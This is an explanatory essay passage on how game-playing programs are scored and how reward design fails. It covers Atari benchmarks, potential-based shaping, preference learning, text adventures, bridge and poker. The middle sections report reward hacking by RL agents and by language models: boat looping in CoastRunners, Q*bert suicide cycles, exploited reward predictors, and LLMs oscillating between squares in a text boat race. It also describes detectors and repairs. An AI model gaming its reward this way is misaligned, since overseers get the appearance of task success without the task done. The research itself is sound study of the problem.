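Whether a program counts as superhuman depends on whose score it is compared with. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner, who averaged 156 points in Seaquest. Researchers now use a human reference score of 42,055 for that game. The tree search that averaged 5,132 points in Seaquest would get more than 10,000% on a scale based on the beginner, but only about 12% on the current one.

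Toromanoff and colleagues argued that the current reference, a professional tester's score, is also too weak. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, they found that human world records had a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a program that combines DQN with six improvements, had a median of about 200%. When they set the world record to 100% instead, their own improved version of Rainbow had a median of 3.1%. That version beat the record in four of 58 games. Go-Explore's 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge are nine times the tester's score but less than 4% of the world record.

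A record is an extreme standard because it is the best result from a large number of players. But record holders were trying to maximise the score, so using records addresses Bellemare and colleagues' concern that people often play for other reasons.

Setting a record can also take hours, while many researchers stopped their programs after 5 or 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap. They let games run for up to 100 hours, stopping early only if a program went five minutes without a reward. The median rose from 2.6% with a five-minute limit to 3.1% without one, so the time limit explains little of the gap in a typical game. They attributed the gap to causes including clipping and weak exploration. They also found programs that collected the same points repeatedly.

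Scores also depended on how researchers ran the games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) described how much test methods had diverged and recommended common rules, including sticky actions. When Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow under those rules, its median score fell from 4.2% of the record to 2.6%. Ecoffet and colleagues objected that Agent57 had mostly been tested on the easier version of the games, without sticky actions.

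Another objection is that people learn much faster than these programs. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that a superhuman program should reach a higher final score than people and need less practice to do so. Agent57 would fail that test because it took 47 years of practice per game.

### Atari research in 2025 and 2026

Atari remains the most widely used benchmark for reinforcement learning, according to *JAXtari* (2026), which rebuilds the games to run faster and lets researchers change the rules. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the old human scores as fixed reference points. Reward clipping still draws criticism, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that it hides part of the reward from the program.

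Much of the current work tests how well programs can play with less practice and less help. Wayfarer plays one copy of a game at a time for 200 million frames, with sticky actions and no information about lives. On ten games chosen for their difficulty, its median score was 69% of the human reference. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it scored higher than the earlier learners tested alongside it but lower than the human reference. None of the programs averaged more than 0 points in Pitfall!. Go-Explore's higher scores from 2020 are consistent with these results, because Wayfarer could not return to saved states and was given no information about rooms or keys.

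Researchers have also begun testing general-purpose models that take in images and text. *AtariBench* (2026) has the models play 20 games in 30-second windows and pauses the game while they choose their actions. Without the pause, they might not react in time, since an enemy shot in Assault can reach the player in about a fifth of a second. The short window avoids endless play, but it excludes any points that a model's preparations would earn after 30 seconds.

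Exploration methods that use search continue to build on Go-Explore. *TopoExplore* (2026) uses Go-Explore as a baseline in Montezuma's Revenge, with the same cells and number of frames. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) tests another search method on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture. The paper adds a special "dead" state to Montezuma's Revenge to stop the program from exploiting a newly discovered bug in the game.

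## CoastRunners, Q*bert and Kangaroo: collecting points instead of finishing

The first points in Montezuma's Revenge are hard to reach, but a player who collects them is on the way to finishing the level. In some other games, points are plentiful, and a program can keep collecting them without getting closer to finishing.

### The boat in the lagoon

Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when the company trained a program on this score.

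The program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not finish the race, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

The human players were presumably trying to win the race, but OpenAI also reports that the program scored more than any player could by completing the course normally. The program's behaviour in the lagoon was therefore a failure of the objective it was given.

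### Q*bert: dying for points

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks and completes a level by changing the colour of every block. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, a method that dates from the 1970s, to train programs to play it. They started with a neural network defined by about 1.7 million numbers and made 798 copies with small random changes. Each copy played one game. A weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies became the starting point for the next round.

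This method has no discount factor, and the researchers did not clip the rewards. Only the total score over all the player's lives counted, up to 25,000 steps.

One of the resulting programs collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the edge of the pyramid. The enemy followed and died. The program lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn an extra life, so it could keep repeating this.

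This failure is harder to classify than the one in CoastRunners, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not compare the cycle's score with the score for completing levels. They found that training often got stuck on simple strategies. In Seaquest, most runs produced a submarine that dived to the bottom and shot left and right until its air ran out, which scores far less than good play. The Q*bert program may also have missed a better strategy that no small random change would have produced.

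Another program found a bug in Q*bert. It completed the first level and then jumped from block to block, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game did not move on to the second level, the blocks started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before the time limit.

The trick worked in only 8 of 30 test games with different starting conditions. The program that used it is probably the paper's best Q*bert program, which averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight games at about 950,000 and 22 at about 15,000 would give nearly the same average, although no single game would score close to it. The best programs from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

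Dharna and colleagues distinguish between flaws in what a program is rewarded for and flaws in the environment, though they note that the boundary is fuzzy. The jumping cycle follows the game's scoring rules, so a designer would have to change the reward to stop it, whereas the blinking blocks need a bug fix.

When rewards were not clipped, large ones also drew programs away from the main task in other games. In Alien, the best program picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear, to kill them as they arrived, but it could not detect when the invincibility ran out.

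### Kangaroo: fighting on the ground floor

In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. She can also punch monkeys for points. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that punching monkeys earns more in total than reaching the joey, and that learning programs tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight.

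They trained standard neural networks and programs they designed themselves. Their programs turn the screen into a list of objects, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree that people can read. Both kinds of program got fairly high scores without completing levels.

The researchers then added a reward for progress towards the joey. The kangaroo has to walk in the opposite direction on each new floor, so the program received a reward for each pixel the kangaroo moved in the right direction and lost the same amount for each pixel it moved back. The program also gained a fifth as much for each pixel the kangaroo climbed. With this reward, their programs completed the level in every test.

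Whether fighting on the ground floor counts as a failure depends partly on the description of the game. Delfosse and colleagues quote one that mentions only the rescue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the object as "to score as many points as you can" while rescuing the baby. A program that only fights monkeys does well at the scoring but never attempts the rescue.

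The rebuilt Atari games in *JAXtari* include a version of Kangaroo that penalises the player for punching monkeys and another with no monkeys. Both versions remove the reason to stay on the ground floor without adding one to climb.

### When a loop beats finishing

A simple calculation shows how large the reward for finishing has to be. Suppose a loop pays 1 point every 10 steps and can go on forever. Finishing takes 100 steps, pays *F* points and ends the game. With a discount factor γ, the loop is worth

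γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰),

and finishing is worth γ¹⁰⁰ × *F*. If γ is 0.99, the loop is worth about 9.5 and each point at the finish is worth about 0.37 now. The program should finish only if *F* is more than 9.5/0.37, or about 26.

A designer might try to make the program care more about the distant finish by raising γ. But this also increases the value of all the later trips round the loop:

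| γ | Value of the endless loop | Present value of 1 point at the finish | *F* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.006 | 252 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 0.37 | 26 |
| 0.999 | 99.5 | 0.90 | 110 |
| 0.9999 | 999 | 0.99 | 1,009 |

When the discount factor γ is 0.95, the prize needed to make finishing worth more than looping is high, because the finish is so far away that its prize is heavily discounted. The required prize is lowest when γ is very close to 0.99, then rises as γ increases further. With no discounting, the loop is worth an unlimited amount, so no finite prize is enough.

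A time limit changes the answer. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 steps and there is no discounting. Looping throughout earns 100 points, while looping for 900 steps and then finishing earns 90 + *F*. If *F* is above 10, finishing is worthwhile, but the program should wait until the last moment, because finishing at once earns only *F*. To make the program go straight to the finish, the prize *F* has to shrink by more than a tenth of a point for every step of delay. A bonus for a fast race time could do this.

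### Rewards that cancel round a loop

Adding rewards to help a program learn is called *reward shaping*, and it can create loops in tasks that had none. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 project that trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a football robot that is rewarded for touching the ball and vibrates against it instead of trying to score.

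Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*. In a race, this could be the distance the boat has covered along the course. When the program moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. A program that goes from A to B to C and back to A therefore receives

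[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Every potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the same is true of any loop.

Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle that has to pass through four places in a row to reach a goal worth 100 points. Each move between places costs 1 point. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back costs 1. The rider can then go back and forth forever, gaining a point on each round trip. If the four places instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns 2, but a move back costs 4. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

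With discounting, a loop does not add up to exactly zero, but the potentials still cancel over the whole game. The extra rewards, starting from situation *s*₀, are

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The term γΦ(*s*₁) cancels with −γΦ(*s*₁), and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀). This depends only on where the program starts, so it changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

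This proves the theorem that a policy is best with the extra rewards if and only if it is best without them. Nearly best policies also stay nearly best. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually ends the game. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward that is not potential-based could change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

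The extra rewards can still speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several learning methods, these rewards have the same effect as adding the potentials to the program's initial estimates of *Q*. A good potential gives the program a head start, and the ideal potential is the true value of each situation.

### What shaping cannot fix

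DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This is fair if the true reward is for finishing the race, but OpenAI's program was rewarded only for its score. If OpenAI had added a potential-based reward for progress along the course, the theorem guarantees that circling in the lagoon would still have been the best policy. The designer would first have to replace the score with a reward for finishing, and could then use potentials to help the program finish.

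The Kangaroo result does not contradict this, even though a reward for progress got the programs to the joey. That reward was a plain change in position, with no γ in front of the new position. When later rewards are discounted, plain changes do not cancel completely. They leave a small reward at every step for being further along, which can make climbing more rewarding than fighting. Delfosse and colleagues' reward worked partly because it could change the best policy. It is also possible that the programs had never found the best policy and the extra reward led them to a different one.

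Rewards of this kind need testing. In the Atari game Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues wanted their program to pass between pairs of flags, so they first gave it a reward based on its horizontal distances from the two flags. It learned to stop between the flags, and they had to add a reward for speed.

Language models can write rewards with the same fault. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o wrote separate rewards for four skills in Kangaroo, which a controller was meant to switch between. The climbing reward gives 0.1 whenever the kangaroo moves up and nothing when she moves down, so a program that maximised it could go up and down the same ladder forever. The reward for collecting fruit includes 0.2 for every step spent at the bell that brings the fruit back, so a program that stood there would also collect reward indefinitely.

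### Asking people which clip is better

If the score favours the wrong behaviour, a designer can try training the program on people's judgements instead, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues did in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of the program playing and picks the one in which better things happen. A neural network, the *reward predictor*, learns to give each moment of play a reward that agrees with these choices. The program trains on the predicted rewards while people keep comparing new clips.

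If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to *A* and *B*, the predictor's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first clip is

e^*A*/(e^*A* + e^*B*).

With totals of 2 and 1, for instance, this is about 73%. If the person picks the second clip, training adjusts the predictor to bring the totals closer together or reverse their order. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

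They tested the method on seven Atari games, with the on-screen score blacked out. Contractors played each game for five minutes and then compared 1.7-second clips. Each program used about 5,500 comparisons, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. As a baseline, they trained other programs with artificial judges that always picked the clip with the higher game reward.

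Programs trained with artificial judges matched or came close to those trained on the score in BeamRider and Pong, and eventually in Seaquest and Q*bert. They improved in Space Invaders and Breakout but never caught up. Programs trained with human judges usually did about as well as those with artificial judges, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the program trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were hard to follow. In the racing game Enduro, the program trained by people did better than the one trained on the score, because people preferred clips in which the car was getting closer to passing another, even before it had earned any points. Each game had only one run with human judges, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

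Christiano and colleagues measured success by the game's own score, so most of these results show how well people's choices can stand in for the score, not whether those choices avoid its faults. In an experiment more relevant to CoastRunners, they trained a program to keep its car level with the other cars in Enduro, which the game does not reward. After about 1,300 comparisons, the program did this for much of the game.

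The instructions for Q*bert told contractors that jumping off the side was "very bad", which would have counted against the evolved program's cycle. But they also told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip. In CoastRunners, a 1.7-second clip of a boat hitting targets in the lagoon might look better than one of a boat on an empty stretch of the course. OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have stopped the circling, but it meant feedback on whole episodes.

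A program can also get stuck in a loop when it maximises a predicted reward. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the program changes.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) supplemented the comparisons with recordings of people playing. Its programs beat plain imitation in seven of nine games and outscored people in two, without using the score. But some exploited the predicted reward. Marklund and colleagues describe a program in Montezuma's Revenge that climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there, because the predictor rewarded being close to success. In Private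 Eye, another moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and kept collecting predicted reward without catching him.

### Detecting and correcting loops

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports similar behaviour in language models playing a small text version of a boat race. The boat gets a reward for entering arrow squares in the right direction, while a hidden score measures its progress round the track. The researchers showed the models the grid and the possible moves but did not tell them the goal. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two squares, and at one point it wrote in its reasoning that it had been doing so. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48 on the hidden score, against 13 for GPT-5-mini.

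The researchers then trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. All of them learned to go back and forth. The two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the models found the loop first and never tried a lap. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking's laps earned only about 24 points of visible reward, so even a model that tried both would have gained little by switching. Encouraging more random choices did not help, and too much randomness made the models' output incoherent.

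Telling a model the goal worked better. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what the best model scored without being told.

Researchers can also look for loops automatically. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors and tested them in 15 environments, including five Atari games. One detector flags games in which the ratio of reward to true performance is unusual, and another flags strange sequences of actions. On 2,156 expert-labelled games, the detectors found 82% of the cases of reward hacking, and 78% of their alarms were correct. Countermeasures reduced reward hacking by up to 55% in controlled tests. The first detector needs a separate measure of the true objective, such as whether the player completed the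 game, and a designer who has one could often use it in the reward.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant loopholes in text games so that software can record each time a model uses one, without anyone having to interpret the model's behaviour. This measures how readily a model exploits known loopholes, but it cannot find unknown ones like the lagoon in CoastRunners.

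A faulty score may need only a small correction. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025) keep the designer's reward and use human comparisons to learn how much to add or subtract for particular moves. On a set of reward-hacking tests, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. CoastRunners looks like a suitable case because most of the score could stay the same if hitting a target again earned nothing.

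## Text adventures and card games: what the counter does not show

Anyone watching the boat in CoastRunners could see that it was not racing. In other games, the outcome depends on something out of sight, which may be a card in an opponent's hand or an action the player took or forgot to take hours earlier.

### Stuck without knowing it

A text adventure describes a scene in words, and the player types commands such as "go north" or "take lamp". Infocom's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1984) begins in a bedroom with a toothbrush. Near the end of the game, a robot called Marvin needs a tool to open a hatch. If the player is missing any of the game's tools, Marvin asks for one of those, and the toothbrush counts as a tool. A player who left the bedroom without it lost no points for doing so, and may find out only now, long after the Earth was destroyed, that it was needed.

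The game designer Andrew Plotkin rated one of his own text adventures "cruel" for this kind of trap. When a reader took this as a comment on its difficulty, Plotkin (1996) set out a scale with five ratings:

| Rating | Can the player get stuck? |
|---|---|
| Merciful | No |
| Polite | Yes, but it is obvious at once |
| Tough | Yes, but the player can see beforehand that a step is irreversible |
| Nasty | Yes, and the player sees that a step was irreversible only after taking it |
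| Cruel | Yes, and the step may not look irreversible even afterwards |

The Zarfian Cruelty Scale measures how much a player has to save and restore the game. In a polite game, one saved file is enough. In a cruel game, the player may need a file saved many rooms earlier. In a later essay, *The Zarfian Cruelty Scale, Revisited*, Plotkin distinguishes losing, where the game ends and the player knows it, from being unable to win because of something that happened earlier. A player who can no longer win can still explore, solve puzzles and collect points.

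### Two players with 50 points

IFWiki's *Cruelty scale* illustrates a merciful game with a key on one side of a bridge and a locked door on the other. A player who forgot the key can walk back for it. Suppose instead that the bridge collapses behind the player, the game can only be finished by going through the door, and picking up the key earns no points. If two players have crossed with 50 points each but only one has the key, only that player can still win.

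A rule based only on the score must give these players the same forecast, because both have 50 points. If half of the players who get this far have the key, and those with it always win while the others always lose, the rule's best forecast is a 50% chance of winning for each player. The true chances are 100% with the key and 0% without it. The history of the score doesn't help either, because both players may have earned the same points in the same order.

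Projecting the score further ahead has the same problem. If there are 100 points' worth of treasure between the bridge and the door, both players' scores can rise from 50 to 150 at the same rate. The difference appears only at the door, when it is too late to act on it.

A program that can save and restore the whole game, as playfun could, has more information than the score, because the saved state records where the key is. If it searched from before the bridge all the way to the door, it would find that only the routes with the key lead to a win, so leaving the key behind is a planning failure for that program.

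A player without a simulator needs memory and a model of how the game works. The player uses memory to keep track of the key still on the ground, and the model to predict, for example, that locked doors will need keys and that this bridge will not bear a second crossing. A player who remembers the key but doesn't expect a locked door has no reason to go back for it. Checking the character's inventory would reveal a missing key, but other facts about the past, such as whether the player was kind to a stranger three scenes ago, may not be shown anywhere.

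Many players guard against this by picking up everything they find. Zork I, which Infocom released in 1980, makes that harder by limiting how much the player can carry.

### Zork I

In Zork I, the player explores an underground empire and brings treasures back to a trophy case in a white house. Players earn points for finding treasures, putting them in the case, solving puzzles and reaching difficult places (Aiken, 2026, *zork-bench*). The maximum score is 350. The score tracks progress fairly closely, but it doesn't show whether the player still has what the rest of the game requires.

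*Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* describes a test in which language models received the game's manual and a guide to beating it, and those that could process images also received a map. Each model played once. GPT-4o-mini dropped its lantern just before going through a trap door that shuts behind the player, and stayed in the dark for the rest of the run. The first visit to the cellar below earns 25 points, so the model's score rose just as it lost its light.

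Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely, but it had picked up a leaflet in the first scene that later kept it from climbing a chimney. It could have fixed this by dropping the leaflet, but the score did not show that the leaflet was the cause.

GPT-5.4 Pro, tested in April 2026, almost reached the end of Zork I. It had died earlier in the run, which apparently costs 10 points, and the map that leads to the ending appears only when the player has all 350. If so, Zork I is a real example of a game in which two players can have equal scores but different prospects. A player who has earned 110 points and died once has the same score as one who has earned 100 and never died, but only the player who never died can still reach 350.

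### Learning from the points: Jericho

*Interactive Fiction Games* (2019) introduced Jericho, which lets programs play a large collection of text adventures, much as the Arcade Learning Environment does for Atari games. Most of the games keep a score, and *Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025) notes that this score is the main reward for learning programs. These programs usually have an easier task than a person typing commands, because they choose from a list of commands the game will accept.

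Programs still earned few points in text adventures. *NAIL* (2019) describes a program that had won a text-adventure competition, and the average scores it reports on Jericho's games range from 1.1% to 3.7% of the maximum. *Interactive Fiction Games* sorts these games into three levels of difficulty and describes the hardest as beyond any learning program of the time. At the easy end, programs could already finish Detective, though without collecting all the points.

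A low score is also hard to interpret. *TALES* (2025), a later set of tests, lists how much of the maximum score a player would have after following a complete solution for a given number of steps:

| Game | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afflicted | 46.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balances | 58.8% | 58.8% | 98% | 98% |
| Anchorhead | 5% | 11% | 29% | 64% |

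In Balances, a player who makes no mistakes has the same score at step 100 as at step 50. A player who got stuck at step 50 would have that score too. In Anchorhead, a score of 11% after 100 steps is as good as the solution's, while in Afflicted it would be very poor.

### TextQuests: checkpoints, clues and restored games

*TextQuests* tests language models on 25 Infocom games, including *Zork I* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. At each of up to 500 steps, the model reads the latest description, writes a short explanation of its plan and gives one command. The full session history stays in its input. The model can't use outside tools such as a notepad or a route planner, because the researchers wanted to measure the model rather than the software around it.

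TextQuests counts checkpoints instead of points, partly because the games' points often rewarded exploration or encouraged replaying. (The Witness, a detective game, has as many as 30 endings.) The checkpoints are the puzzles and events a player must get through to finish each game. A model's progress is the highest percentage of checkpoints it has reached, so a model that passes 12 of 20 and then gets stuck receives 60%.

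Checkpoints measure progress towards the ending better than points do, but they don't show whether a model can still win. As with the two players at the bridge, a model at 60% that has thrown away an essential object gets the same result as a model at 60% that can still finish the game. This matters little for ranking how far models got. It would matter more if someone used the checkpoints as a reward, because the model would lose no reward when it made the game unwinnable.

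TextQuests also saves the game after every command and lets the model return to any earlier step. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, this improved progress by more than 10% after 500 steps, compared with 6% for the weaker Grok 3 mini. A likely explanation is that going back helps only a model that can work out where it went wrong.

In one version of the test, the models received Infocom's official hint booklets. GPT-5 made the most progress in both versions, reaching 37.8% without hints and 70.0% with them. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 33.9% to 68.0%. The researchers list the number of completed games for 18 other models, none of which finished a game without hints. With hints, Claude Opus 4 finished four.

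The booklets explain some of how the game works, which a new player doesn't yet know. In Wishbringer, for example, the player can wish for rain only while holding an umbrella, and the booklet adds, "So maybe you should hold onto it." A player who reads this knows that losing the umbrella could matter, long before any points depend on it.

Hints don't cover what a model has already done. As sessions grew to more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), models began to make mistakes about earlier events. Some treated objects they had never taken as already picked up. In Zork I, models gave the Studio as the place where they had dropped a matchbook, when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In Wishbringer, most models that climbed a cliff had trouble getting down, although they only had to reverse the directions recorded in their history.

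### Text adventures in 2026

Early in 2026, language models still did badly at Zork I without a guide. Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google up to 500 moves per game. The models averaged less than 10% of the points, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 out of 350. Instructions based on the game's manual made no difference. ChatGPT went back several times to a mailbox it had already emptied.

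In one run, Claude dropped its lantern to mark its path through a maze and later entered a dark area without it. Gerrits thought markers were unnecessary because the model could retrace its steps from the transcript. But the rooms in this maze have identical descriptions, so without a dropped object, the transcript doesn't show directly whether the player has returned to an earlier room or found a new one. Claude's mistake was to use the lantern as the marker, since it needed the lantern in the dark.

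In Aiken's April 2026 test, the models could take notes and draw maps, but most still found only a couple of treasures and fewer than half of the rooms in 500 turns. People who had never played before did about as well in an hour, although one Claude Sonnet run got further.

Stronger models have since done better. In *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* (2026), James tested models on his own ten-room adventure, so they could not have read a solution. The player has to find three keys and work out how a crank turns a rotating room. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to solve it, using software that had it keep a log of its actions as memory, and a map of causes and effects and a list of hypotheses as a model of the game.

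Claude has also finished Zork, using some knowledge of the puzzles from its training and a little from the web. It got through the maze by marking rooms and working out how they were connected.

### Searching one deal at a time

Memory is less help with an opponent's cards, because the player has never seen them. One common method is to guess them many times over. Cazenave and Ventos (2019), in *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge*, describe how the best bridge programs of the time chose a card:

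1. Deal the unseen cards at random in a way that fits what the program knows.
2. For each card it could play, calculate the result in that deal if everyone could see all the cards.
3. Repeat this for many deals, add up the results and play the card with the highest total.

This can lead to a bad choice even if every calculation is correct. Suppose an opponent holds one card, equally likely to be red or black. The player can stop and take 6 points, or continue and guess the colour, scoring 10 points for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

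| Choice | Card is red | Card is black | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Continue and guess red | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Continue and guess black | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Continue, as the program values it | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The program finds that it can continue and guess red in the red deal, and continue and guess black in the black deal. It therefore values continuing at 10 points and turns down the 6. But a real player can't see the card and has to make the same guess in both deals, so continuing is worth only 5.

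This error is called *strategy fusion*, because the program combines the best strategies for different deals into one that nobody could carry out. Points are a sensible objective here, but the program's forecast of them is wrong. Looking further ahead would not correct the forecast, since the program already searches every deal to the end. *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) uses bridge to show why sampling more deals would not correct it either.

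Strategy fusion also makes information look worthless. If the player could pay 1 point to see the card before deciding, they would guess correctly and finish with 9 points, 3 more than they would get by stopping. The program would not pay, because it already calculates an expected score of 10 without seeing the card.

Cazenave and Ventos give an example from bridge, where each player puts down one card per round and the highest card usually wins the round, or *trick*. One player, the declarer, controls two of the four hands. Their spades are the king, jack, 10 and 7 in one hand and the ace, 9, 8 and 6 in the other. The only high spade missing is the queen. A declarer who knows which opponent has it can trap it and win all four spade tricks. The queen's position is specified in every deal the program generates, so the program counts on four tricks every time, although a declarer who has to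 guess will make them only about half the time. A good declarer would first play other suits to learn more about who holds which cards, but the program's count gives it no reason to do so.

### When the opponent knows more

Frank and Basin identified a second problem, *non-locality*, in which the right choice at one point depends on what could have happened elsewhere in the game. Cazenave and Ventos illustrate it with three equally likely deals and an opponent who can see all the cards. The opponent chooses between two branches:

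- On the left branch, the player has two moves. One wins only in deal 1, and the other wins in deals 2 and 3.
- On the right branch, the player can win only in deal 1.

If the opponent goes left, the player should choose the move that wins only in deal 1, even though the other move wins in both deal 2 and deal 3. In those two deals the opponent would go right, where the player loses, so if the opponent goes left, it is probably deal 1. The move that wins in deal 1 therefore wins a third of all games, while the other wins none.

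The program in *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* deals with both problems by listing each plan's wins and losses across the deals, so that [1 0 0] is a plan that wins only in the first. It removes strategy fusion by making the same move in all deals that it can't tell apart. It also keeps [1 0 0] alongside [0 1 1], even though [1 0 0] has the lower average, because a choice earlier in the game may favour it. A more recent method, from *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024), reduces strategy fusion by delaying the point at which the search treats the cards as visible.

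Searching deals separately was still good enough for WBridge5, the 2019 computer bridge champion. The same card is often best in most deals, and then it doesn't matter that the program searches each deal as if the cards were known. That assumption does much more harm in poker, because so much of the game consists of hiding one's cards.

### Poker: searching over beliefs

A small poker game shows what a program has to track instead. The player holds a king, and the opponent is equally likely to hold an ace, which beats the king, or a queen, which loses to it. The pot holds 2 chips. The opponent bets 1 more, and the player can fold or pay 1 chip to call. Calling wins 3 chips against a queen and loses 1 against an ace.

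The opponent always bets with an ace. How good it is to call depends on how often they also bet with a queen, which would be a bluff:

| Opponent bets with a queen | Chance that the bettor has a queen | Average gain from calling |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0% | −1 |
| one time in three | 25% | 0 |
| always | 50% | +1 |

Over six hands in the middle row, the opponent might hold an ace three times and a queen three times. The opponent bets with all three aces and one of the queens, so one bet in four is a bluff. Calling all four bets gains 3 chips once and loses 1 chip three times, for an average of 0.

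The player sees the same king, pot and bet in every row. As with the two players on 50 points, nothing the player can see shows whether calling is good or bad. A program that picks the opponent's card at random, without taking the bet into account, would give the queen a 50% chance and always call.

Poker programs therefore evaluate a *belief state*, which consists of everything both players can see plus a probability for each hand either of them might hold. After a bet, the program multiplies each hand's probability by how often a player would bet with it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the middle row, the ace has 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the queen has 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.167, which become 75% and 25% after rescaling.

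The program also has to consider the hands it doesn't hold, because its opponent can't rule them out. If it bet only with aces, the opponent would learn to fold to every bet. It needs one plan for all its possible hands, in which the strong hands make the bluffs believable.

The beliefs depend on how the players bet, and the best way to bet depends on the beliefs. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* handles this circularity by playing the game against itself many times in simulation. After each round, it calculates how much better every alternative would have done, then chooses those with the largest accumulated gains more often. In the small game, too much bluffing makes calling more attractive, and frequent calling then makes bluffing less attractive. The players' average behaviour settles at bluffing with a third of the queens and calling two thirds of the bets, at which point neither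 player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Full-sized poker is too large to search to the end from every decision, so programs need an evaluation function for beliefs about the players' hands. DeepStack, a 2017 program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, looks a limited number of actions ahead, then uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth from the pot, the shared cards and the probabilities of both players' hands. It beat professional players over about 44,000 hands. ReBeL, which Facebook's researchers published in 2020, learned its evaluation function by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did, but with beliefs in place of board positions.

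These programs can list every possibility because a Texas hold'em player has only two private cards, which makes 52 × 51/2 = 1,326 possible hands. A bridge declarer sees their own hand and their partner's, and the other 26 cards can be split between the two opponents in 10,400,600 ways, which helps explain why bridge programs kept sampling deals. In NetHack, a program cannot list every possibility because most of each level is out of sight until the player explores it.

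## NetHack: high scores without winning

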